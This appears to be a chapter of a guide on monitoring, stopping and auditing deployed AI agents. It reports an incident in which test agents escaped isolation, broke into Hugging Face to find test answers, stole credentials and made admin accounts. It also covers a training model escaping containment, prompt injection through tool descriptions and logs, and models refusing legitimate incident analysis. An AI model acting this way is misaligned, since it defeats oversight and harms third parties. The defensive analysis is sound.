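The most useful overview of the obstacles is by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4. CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The report puts attendance at over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, to which the table adds examples for the invoice agent:

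| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many payments do clerks later reverse? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How long do payments wait at the gateway? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Do clerks understand why an invoice came to them? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | How often does the agent try to pay an unknown account? |
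| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does the company keep payment records for as long as the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do small suppliers wait longer than large ones? |

A security team should look beyond the fourth row. The six agencies say that slow or unusual performance can be a sign of a compromised agent, so a change in waiting times may interest the SOC as well as the accounts department.

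Several of the obstacles directly affect security. Participants had trouble collecting logs from systems spread across different infrastructure. They wanted standards for monitoring and didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Some couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, or which AI services employees used on personal accounts. One participant said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. A company can easily fix that last problem by writing beside each alert who receives it and what that person should check first.

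A harder problem is that few cases have known answers. A company can't measure how often a detector is right unless it knows which actions were harmful, and in daily operation it may learn this late or never. A supplier, for example, may take a month to complain that its payment went elsewhere. Participants also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds. Detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself is the only obstacle that Rao and colleagues list under security alone.

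The report collects opinions and doesn't test any monitoring method. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, when agents did much less unsupervised work, so some of the missing tools may now exist. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop comments, which may mean researchers think about attacks more than the people who run these systems do.

### Rules, departures from normal and models that read records

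There are three main ways to find harmful actions in all these records:

| Method | What it might catch | What it might miss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Two payments for one invoice | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Someone has to maintain the rules |
| Departure from normal | A task that looks up 60 suppliers when most look up one | Harm that resembles ordinary work | False alarms whenever the work changes |
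| A model that reads the record | A polite message asking a clerk to change bank details | Whatever the record leaves out | Cost, delay and inconsistent judgement |

A monitoring rule can be broader than a gateway rule because a false alert does less harm than a wrongly blocked payment. The gateway shouldn't block payments to every supplier that sends three invoices in a week, but the analyst could reasonably review new suppliers that do.

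Conventional security products mostly look for malicious behaviour. Canale and Soulis argue that companies should instead check whether an agent is authorised, because its actions are usually what its user asked for. The same applies to single actions. A rule that checks for a purchase order will find the document-signing renewal more reliably than a detector looking for strange behaviour.

Detectors that learn from past runs have had very mixed results. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several. TraceAegis compares each run with learned templates and scores above 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but it needs labelled examples for each scenario. MindGuard detects poisoned tools well but needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents its model won't have. Another, trained on 35,000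 synthetic traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. At that rate, the invoice company would get more than 6,600 false alerts from 10,000 legitimate invoices.

A model that reads the record can recognise kinds of harm that nobody listed in advance. It seems natural to expect such a model to be the best detector, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found otherwise for one common failure, in which an agent wrongly reports success. The researchers compared language models acting as judges with a small conventional machine-learning program that used the structure of each run. Each method could flag 10% of runs:

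| | Small program | Best language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False successes caught | 72% | 13% |
| Time per run | 1.19 milliseconds | About 4,000 milliseconds |

Flagging runs at random would have caught about 10%, so the judge was barely better than chance. The test covered failed tasks, not attacks, and a model with better instructions or access to the affected system might do much better. The small program wasn't accurate enough to act alone, since half of the runs it flagged were fine, but the result is a good reason to try a program like this first.

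The two approaches can also work together. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes sending agents' records to an isolated logging environment, where fixed checks select pending actions for a language model to examine and, if necessary, block. This costs much less than having a model examine everything, but the model doesn't examine any action the fixed checks miss.

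### Why "normal" is hard to define

A payroll program does the same thing every month, so any change is worth investigating, but an agent can take different routes to the same result. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, points out that randomness in the model's output and tool availability can produce different runs from the same starting point. It concludes that testers have to define how much variation is acceptable instead of expecting an exact repeat.

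Normal behaviour also changes over time, as the agent's memory grows, the company updates the model, or invoices pile up at the end of the quarter. Switching model providers can also change the measured usage. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, includes text reused from a cache, while Anthropic's main count leaves it out. A company that switched providers might therefore get an alert about a sudden change in usage even though the agent was doing the same work. Mirto and colleagues found only 14 papers mainly about how well an agent's behaviour holds up over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general.

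A copy of the invoice agent that runs for forty seconds has no history of its own, so the company has to compare it with other copies of the same version doing the same job. After an update, the company can run the new version on last month's invoices, with payments switched off, to set a new baseline. It should also read a sample of the runs used for any baseline, because renewals will look normal if the agent has been renewing subscriptions since its first day.

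It helps to measure things that stay the same however the agent does the task. The agent may look up the supplier before or after the purchase order, and neither is suspicious. But every payment should correspond to one invoice, one purchase order and one supplier.

Steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm. Suppose an injected instruction makes each copy of an agent look up one extra supplier per invoice and put a few digits of that supplier's bank details in the payment reference. Neither step looks alarming on its own, since two suppliers may have similar names and payment references often contain odd numbers. After a month, the agent would have made 10,000 extra lookups. An alert on unusual tasks would probably miss this because every task would look alike, but a daily count of lookups per invoice would easily catch it because the number would have doubled from one to two.

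### A thousand alerts for nine harmful actions

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

The 0.1% is the detector's false positive rate. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which compares rules, anomaly detection and language models on security logs, defines this as the share of normal cases that a detector flags. Buyers can easily mistake it for the share of alerts that are false, which in this example is over 99%. If a share p of actions is harmful, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is:

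p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Because p is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Catching all 10 harmful actions would add just one true alert, while halving f would remove 500 false ones.

Now suppose that a second check examines only the alerts, and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones:

| | First detector | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | About 8 |
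| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 45% |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | About 2 |
| Analysts' time, at five minutes an alert | 84 hours | 1.5 hours |

The company misses one more harmful action but needs one analyst for part of a morning instead of a team of ten or eleven. In practice it would probably miss fewer, because analysts are unlikely to read the thousandth alert of the day carefully. False alerts do even more harm if they also interrupt employees. Canale and Soulis warn that users will lose trust in a detector within a day if it interrupts every software build.

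This calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, so that the second is no more likely to misjudge an action that the first misjudged than any other. If both checks react to large payments, the second will also flag many of the legitimate large payments that the first flagged. If it kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, the analysts would have about 208 alerts, of which 8 were real. In the study of false successes, the scores of the small program and the language-model judge had a correlation of 0.41, so they overlapped considerably, though each caught some cases that the other missed. A company should therefore measure the second check on alerts that the first has produced.

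The 0.1% may be optimistic too. At launch, the judging model in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which here would mean about 4,000 false alerts a day. But harmful actions often come in groups. If all ten belong to one task, catching any one of them may be enough. Grouping alerts by task would also give analysts fewer to read.

The invoice company has a much easier job. At 30,000 actions a month, a 0.1% false positive rate means about 30 false alerts, or one or two each working day. One analyst can check those without a second detector.

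### Storage, privacy and secrets

Agents produce a lot of text, and much of it is repeated because the harness usually resends all the text so far at each step. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 model calls and each adds 2,000 characters. Saving the full text at every call would take about 40 million characters, while saving only the new text would take 400,000. The six agencies recommend storage-efficient logging for this reason, and they warn that repetitive logs also make it harder to find anything meaningful.

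Privacy is a better reason than storage to collect less data. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, replies and the details of tool calls unless a company chooses to include them. Holloran supports this default because prompts contain personal information and a monitoring supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Under this default, however, an analyst can see that an agent used the payments tool but not how much it tried to pay.

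A compromise is to keep a short structured record of every action, like the one for the renewal, and store the full text separately for a limited time. The invoice company might keep the text for 30 days, or longer for any task that triggered an alert, and require analysts to give a reason for opening it. It should keep the short records much longer. The attacker in the Drift theft broke in months before using the stolen tokens, so investigators with only 30 days of records would have missed the break-in.

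Short records can also be intrusive. They show when the head of accounts payable starts work and how quickly the purchasing manager answers requests. Removing names may not be enough, since Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and activity details can identify the user behind an agent. The company should tell employees what it records and decide in advance that managers can't use the records to judge performance. Otherwise, some employees may switch to personal AI accounts.

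Logs can also capture secrets. If an agent opens a configuration file that contains a key, a full log of the tool's result will contain the key too. The agencies warn that agent systems are already attractive targets because of the user data and keys they gather, and a central log of everything the agents read would be another. Software should remove recognisable keys before it writes the log, because a later clean-up may leave copies in backups. The company should replace any key that still ends up in the log. It can also record a supplier's number instead of the supplier's bank details, as the renewal record does.

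### Harm that no single agent causes

Suppose the company adds a purchasing agent to handle invoices that have no purchase order. It can raise orders of up to $2,000 with suppliers on file. The document-signing notice arrives, the invoice agent finds no order, and the gateway passes the request to purchasing as usual. This time the purchasing agent responds by raising an order for $1,200. The invoice agent finds the new order, everything matches, and the gateway allows the payment.

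Neither agent has exceeded its limits, so monitoring them separately would give no reason for an alert. Yet the company has again entered into a contract that no person approved. Requiring a purchase order was a useful check only while people raised the orders.

The six agencies argue that the risks of agent systems often come from interactions between parts, so analysing each part alone is insufficient and local logs rarely give full visibility. In one of their scenarios, a small flaw leads several agents to keep revising their plans and handing unclear tasks to each other. The traffic strains the system, some agents start producing false results, and others accept those results as true. Mirto and colleagues likewise say that failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents interact.

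This argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence. The agencies' scenario is hypothetical, and Mirto and colleagues find that research on groups of agents relies mainly on benchmarks, so nobody can say how often such failures happen in companies. But the failure in the purchasing example requires only two sensible rules that nobody checked together. Auditors have long looked for the same weakness among human clerks.

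Monitoring a group doesn't replace monitoring each agent, since someone still has to find out which one to stop. Group monitoring also needs records that link the agents' work. The two agents had separate task numbers, so their records should include the invoice number that connects them. When one agent gives work to another, the second agent's record should name the task that the work came from. A paper cited by Rao and colleagues notes that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant, so the order of events may be uncertain when agents act within moments of each other.

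Much of the harm is easier to find in the systems that the agents share. The payment system can total what all the agents pay each supplier. The harness can count how often a task passes from one agent to another, which would reveal the endless replanning in the agencies' scenario. To find the renewal, the company can list every payment for which an agent raised the purchase order after the invoice date. Someone in purchasing could read a week's list in a few minutes and cancel the subscription within the supplier's refund period, if there is one.

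## Responding to incidents at machine speed

An analyst who finds an unexplained payment in the records has to act while the agent may still be running. Responders often begin by disconnecting an infected computer, but an agent may not run on a single computer. Copies of the invoice agent start and finish within a minute, each can hold several credentials, and some of their requests may already be queued in other systems.

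### What to do, in order

Suppose the invoice company has given its agent an MCP tool, run by another firm, that checks suppliers' tax numbers. Overnight, an attacker changes the tool's description so that it also asks for bank details. By 10:20 the agent has sent it the details of 60 suppliers, and the analyst gets an alert. The response has six steps:

1. Stop the work. The analyst has the harness start no new tasks and pause the running copies. Deleting them would destroy evidence.
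2. Revoke the authority. The token service cancels every token the copies hold, and the analyst tries one to confirm that it fails.
3. Contain the tool. The gateway blocks the tax tool for every agent, since other agents may use it too.
4. Establish what took effect. The analyst uses the ledger, gateway and server records to list the payments made and the data sent, and cancels any payments still waiting for release.
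5. Repair. The company warns the 60 suppliers, double-checks any request to change their bank details, and deletes notes the agents saved that morning. The agent restarts without the tool and at first only recommends payments.
6. Learn. The company sets the gateway to refuse any tool whose description has changed since someone approved it, then repeats the attack on a test copy.

Stopping an agent, revoking its access and containing the incident should take minutes, because none of these steps requires knowing what went wrong. Finding out which of the agent's actions took effect may take days, and the agent shouldn't make payments again until someone has done so.

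### Why stopping and revoking are separate

The payment system doesn't check whether the agent is still running when it validates a token. If the harness stops a copy of the agent, that copy's token stays valid until it expires or someone cancels it, so anyone able to use the token can still do so.

Revoking a token changes a record at the token service but doesn't stop the running program. The model keeps producing requests, and when one fails, it may try another credential it can access. An agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with a token it had found on the founder's machine.

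| Action | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | New requests from that copy | Use of its tokens by others, payments already in the queue, sub-agents running elsewhere |
| Revoke the token | New requests with that token, once the receiving system knows of the cancellation | The running copy, its other credentials, and work on data it has already read |

Stopping a misbehaving agent first usually makes sense, because one command keeps it from using any of its credentials. If someone has stolen a token, however, revoking the token comes first. The thief in the Drift case used the tokens from outside Drift, so shutting Drift down would not have ended the thief's access.

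### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented agent incident so far took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents in the test got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

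The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First of about 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production system first discloses internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents first run a command of their own on Hugging Face's systems |
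| 13 July, 14:14 | Last reconstructed action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running their first code. According to OpenAI, they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets and some records of search queries.

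The harm could easily have been worse. According to a Hugging Face employee cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to do damage would have had no reason to use that mode.

The two companies' first accounts didn't match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that its own software had processed. OpenAI's later report includes both. The agents used credentials already exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets.

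Some dates also differ. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes what the agents did on other companies' systems beforehand, whereas OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI's report dates its first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, but the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's conference talk, lists it under 16 July. According to both, OpenAI got in touch because it was a Hugging Face customer and wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data.

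### How the alarm was raised

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack. The company uses a language model to sort security records and separate real signals from daily noise. The alarm came from correlating several signals, none of which revealed the attack on its own.

Hugging Face still detected the intrusion late. The agents had been moving through its systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and the company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that the agents' early reconnaissance used low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate. Hugging Face adds that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked.

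A threshold for single events will miss an attacker like this. Suppose a company escalates any event with a suspicion score of at least 80 out of 100, and an agent makes 500 attempts that each score 20. None would reach an analyst, although 500 unusual attempts by one account on a Saturday clearly justify a phone call. Adding up the scores for each account would catch them, but it would also raise some false alarms about legitimate software that is very active.

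Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. This suggests that paging was part of the problem, and it is probably the easiest of its changes for another company to copy. SANS also recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. No legitimate program should use a fake credential, so a single attempt justifies an immediate response.

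The total number of actions includes 4,914 from 9 and 10 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, according to figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. A person could match that pace for a while, but the agents' advantage was that they kept it up for days and could try another path whenever one failed.

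### Rebuilding the timeline

To find out what had taken effect, Hugging Face had to review the agents' log of 17,600 actions. At one minute per action, this would take one person about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The company used AI agents instead. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days, which is plausible given the length of the log.

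Hugging Face was also lucky to retrieve some of the agents' logs while stopping the attack. The agents had used a poorly secured program on another company's cloud service as their base, and the logs came from there. Most victims will have to rely on their own logs.

The first models Hugging Face tried, which Forlini reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. An investigator has to give the model real attack commands and ask what they do, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish that from an attacker's request. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so the attack data and the stolen credentials in it didn't leave the company.

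Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident, though it doesn't want providers to drop their safeguards. A large company can follow this advice, but the invoice company, with one analyst, probably can't run a big model itself. It could ask its model provider in advance about access for security work. The Record reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme of this kind, but only after the incident. The invoice company could also hire a response firm that already has suitable tools.

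Analysis by AI has its own risks. SANS notes that the log was full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled hostile software, so an investigator could reconstruct events that never happened. It recommends rebuilding affected systems from copies known to be clean, without waiting for a complete account of the attack. Hugging Face rebuilt the servers the agents had taken over and closed the flaws they had used to get in. It also replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters.

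### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and found that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service for software packages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Their mistake is understandable, because hacking is expected in a hacking test. But the scanning was outside the test's intended limits, which would have been a better criterion than whether the behaviour looked like an attack.

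On 5 July, after the package service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back on the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI had closed the first route to the internet without learning enough about why agents kept looking for one. Its report says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

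The events of 19 July show what a slow response costs:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of an underlying server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

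OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and the agents did most of their damage in that time. The new administrator account existed for another seven hours and 18 minutes. Stopping the runs protected OpenAI from the agents in them, but anyone else with the account's password could still have used it during that period.

A leftover key caused a similar problem. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model in a separate test found the key among files left behind and made themselves a new administrator token. Cancelling the old tokens wouldn't have prevented this, since anyone with the signing key can make more. A company whose signing key is stolen has to replace the key and everything signed with it.

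OpenAI also had to find out whom else its agents had affected. Investigators examined files the agents had stored in an outside account and found credentials belonging to Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. These matching details established the link. A victim that can safely share such details with its partners and suppliers early may therefore find the cause sooner.

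By 28 July, OpenAI had counted four affected accounts on four outside services, according to Forlini. One belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, but the agents hadn't compromised Modal's own platform. A company whose agent gets out of control should also search for affected accounts, starting with every outside address the agent contacted and every credential it read. The other parties may have no record of the agent's purpose and may not even know that it was an agent.

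Finding every copy of the model took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, then found another, little-used version on 29 July. A stop order covers only the agents on the list, so it helps to have an inventory of agents and models drawn up before an incident.

### A halt in 35 seconds

Two months later, on 20 September, OpenAI was again slow to stop a model. A research model in training got online, and the company took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. An emergency stop that nobody has tested under realistic conditions may not work when it's needed.

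In November, OpenAI described its protections from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include a central system for stopping work, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system covers every job in which a model produces output on OpenAI's research computers, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause. Output also stops if the system goes down. The invoice company can apply the same principle by making its harness stop whenever it loses contact with the stop control.

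The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job. On 19 July, the runs continued for five and a half hours after the alert, so a faster switch alone would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has therefore set deadlines for people too. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find concerning activity. Staff who receive an urgent page then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

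If both half-hours had been used in full, the runs on 19 July would have stopped shortly after 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. The new rule works because it pauses a test by default unless someone can show that it is harmless. The June test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

Halting agents still leaves their credentials, accounts and queued actions in place. OpenAI's system stops model output, so someone then has to revoke any access the agents have and find whatever they created. On the night of 19 July, that included 22 administrator accounts, six groups of running programs and 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

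### How quickly a break-in can happen

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, but criminals and governments can also use agents. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry, summarises two cases. In one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group linked to China used Claude Code against about 30 targets. In the other, a single operator used two AI products to attack nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks. The entry argues that the second attack would previously have taken a team. That is plausible, but the entry relies on accounts by companies that sell AI or security products.

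Better evidence on speed comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest of these networks. Its designers followed many good security practices and, unlike in AISI's earlier tests, planted no route for the models to find. Both of these OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. The figures are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

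| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts, so the cost of an attack will no longer protect companies too small to interest a skilled human attacker.

The conditions of the test favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which customers normally can't do. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. AISI acknowledges in its report on trends in frontier AI that its test networks have lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The result shows that these models can break into a well-built network when nobody is watching, but it doesn't show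 how often a good security team would stop them.

Attackers can run models with downloadable weights without a provider's safeguards. In AISI's tests in 2025, these models were six to ten months behind the best models. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that the gap doesn't predict how soon these models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Defenders may find the times more useful than the success rates. With a median run of 15.4 hours, a team that responds within an hour has time to intervene. But an alert left from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday waits 63 hours, long enough for four consecutive median runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, slightly less than the time between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and its first attempt to stop the runs.

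### How much to automate

Companies can automate sorting alerts, investigating them and acting on them. The evidence for the first two is encouraging but thin. Hugging Face used AI for both in a real incident, with good results, but companies are more likely to publish successes than cases in which their AI missed an attack. The UK government is testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because artificial tests give a limited understanding of real work, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026).

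OpenAI says that its current monitor, which examines models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is promising, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the monitor should be good at recognising that one. It is harder to predict how well it would detect the next incident and how many false alarms it would raise.

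The main argument for letting software act alone, which is riskier than letting it investigate, is that people are slow and sometimes absent. Test agents shouldn't read stored secrets, so on 19 July a rule could have paused them at once, before anyone understood the whole attack. Managers can approve such actions in advance, so that people still make the judgment, but under less pressure. OpenAI is working on a version of this that would end a test if the people it pages don't respond.

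People are still better placed to judge consequences that the records don't show. An analyst may know that today is payroll day, or that a strange burst of activity is a planned test. Such knowledge can also mislead, as it did on 27 June, when responders recognized a test and wrongly concluded that it could continue.

There is also a danger that an attacker will mislead the responding software. Records of an attack contain text the attacker wrote, so a model that reads them is exposed to prompt injection like any other agent. If that model can disable accounts or delete files, an instruction hidden in a log could turn it against the company. A safer arrangement lets the model read and recommend, while fixed software carries out a short list of actions that someone can undo:

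| Response | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Pause one task, or hold its payments | Software |
| Cancel one task's token | Software, since the agent can get another after a false alarm |
| Block one tool for every agent | Software if the tool's description has changed, otherwise a person |
| Stop every copy of an agent | Software on strong evidence, otherwise a person with a deadline |
| Shut down a system that customers or staff depend on | A person |
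| Delete servers, accounts or logs | A person, after someone has saved the evidence |

Deletion comes last because it can destroy evidence investigators need. When OpenAI took its package service offline on 5 July, it kept a copy of the storage.

### A wrong shutdown or an hour's delay

Whether software should act on an alert immediately or wait for a person depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose stopping something on a false alarm does harm C, and waiting an hour for a person does extra harm D when the alarm is real. If a share p of alerts are real, stopping automatically does less harm on average when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p is greater than C ÷ (C + D).

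Pausing one invoice might cost the invoice company a couple of dollars in clerk time. Stopping every copy of the agent for an hour would delay about 57 invoices and cost $300 in staff time. Shutting down the payment system would also stop payroll and refunds, which would cost $50,000. The amounts are invented, and the losses from delay assume that the company recovers part of what an attacker takes.

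| Automatic response | Cost if the alarm is false | Extra loss from an hour's delay if it is real | Share of alerts that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one invoice | $2 | $5,000 | 0.04% |
| Stop every copy of the agent | $300 | $20,000 | 1.5% |
| Shut down the payment system | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

The company's monitoring produces about 30 false alerts a month. If it also catches one real attack a year, about 0.3% of its alerts are real. Even at that rate, pausing single invoices is justified because it would cost $720 a year and avoid a $5,000 loss. But stopping every copy of the agent at each alert would cost $108,000 a year to avoid a $20,000 loss.

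A second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and only 1% of false ones would justify letting software stop the agent when both checks agree. The company would wrongly stop the agent three or four times a year, at a cost of about $1,100, but would avoid an average loss of $18,000. No realistic improvement would justify automatically shutting down the payment system, because about seven in ten alerts would have to be real.

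These results depend on how often real attacks happen, which the company can only guess. With one attack every ten years, even pausing single invoices would cost slightly more than it saved. The wider stops depend more on that guess, so the company should review them after counting its own false alarms for a few months.

The calculation also assumes that false alarms happen by accident. An outsider who discovers that a strange invoice stops all payments could send one every hour and keep the company's suppliers waiting for their money. A strange invoice should therefore pause only its own payment. A wider automatic stop should require evidence that an outsider can't easily fake, such as a payment in the ledger that the gateway never handled.

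## Testing, auditing and proving that the controls work

The invoice company can now limit, monitor and stop its agent, but only its own security team has reason to believe these controls work. Before the board accepts the risk, it needs to know how much the company could lose because of the agent. Customers ask about their data before they sign a contract, an insurer has to set a premium, and a regulator may demand records after something goes wrong.

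A company's confidence in its own controls gives an insurer little evidence that they work. RSA, which sells identity-security software, surveyed 2,551 security and technology leaders at organisations with at least 2,500 employees. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 49% of those who were extremely confident of finding every agent had had an agent-related incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that some companies may have invested after an incident and become more confident, or that companies may be more confident than their controls justify. An insurer can't tell from a rating on a form which explanation applies, so RSA's chief executive advises underwriters to ask for evidence instead.

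### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers often use the broader term "assurance case". Mirto and colleagues found that published work on how to satisfy regulators about agents relies mainly on such cases and on analysis of the rules.

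Suppose the company wants to claim that its agent cannot pay an unapproved supplier. Nobody can test the claim until the company defines its terms. Here the agent is the exact model, harness and tools in the company's inventory, and an approved supplier is one whose bank account is on file in the payment system. The claim then depends on four smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
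|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only through the gateway | The agent's server tries to reach the payment system directly and fails | Someone gives the agent a second credential |
| The payment system refuses accounts that aren't on file | Payments to 20 unlisted accounts fail, and one to a listed account succeeds | An update changes the rule |
| The agent can't add or change an account | Its list of permissions, and failed attempts with its credentials | An administrator widens its access |
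| Clerks phone the supplier before they change an account | Call records for a sample of changes, and a fake request as a test | A busy clerk trusts a message from the agent |

The first three are about software that applies the same rule every time, so a few tests give good evidence for them. The phone calls depend on people and are probably the weakest part. If the company has records of a call for only 38 of 40 changes, it can't honestly say "cannot". It can tell the board that the agent can't pay an account that isn't on file, but that two accounts in the sample were added to the file without a recorded call, and that this step needs fixing.

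The case doesn't cover the document-signing renewal, because that supplier is approved. The company needs a separate claim that no agent can enter into a new commitment, and the purchasing agent that raised its own order would disprove it.

Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. The invoice company can guard against this by asking someone who didn't build the agent to try to refute each row of the table, starting with the last column.

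### Testing parts, combinations and people

Testing should start with the controls that don't depend on the model, because these tests take little effort and a failure makes the later ones pointless. A tester can leave the rest of the system unchanged and replace the model with a short script that requests whatever an attacker would want, such as a payment to an unlisted account, a second payment for the same invoice or a payment with a cancelled token. This tests the controls on the assumption that an attacker has completely fooled the model. Each forbidden request also needs a permitted counterpart, as in the access tests for the clerk's web page.

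Testers next try combinations of tools, with the real model back in place. Five tools can form 60 sequences of three different tools, but 20 can form 6,840, which is too many to test. It makes sense to start with sequences that lead from an outsider's text to an action, or from a changed record to an action that relies on it. Mirto and colleagues point out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context, so there may be no single correct output to compare with. Testers can instead write down what must be true after every run, such as that a person approved every new commitment.

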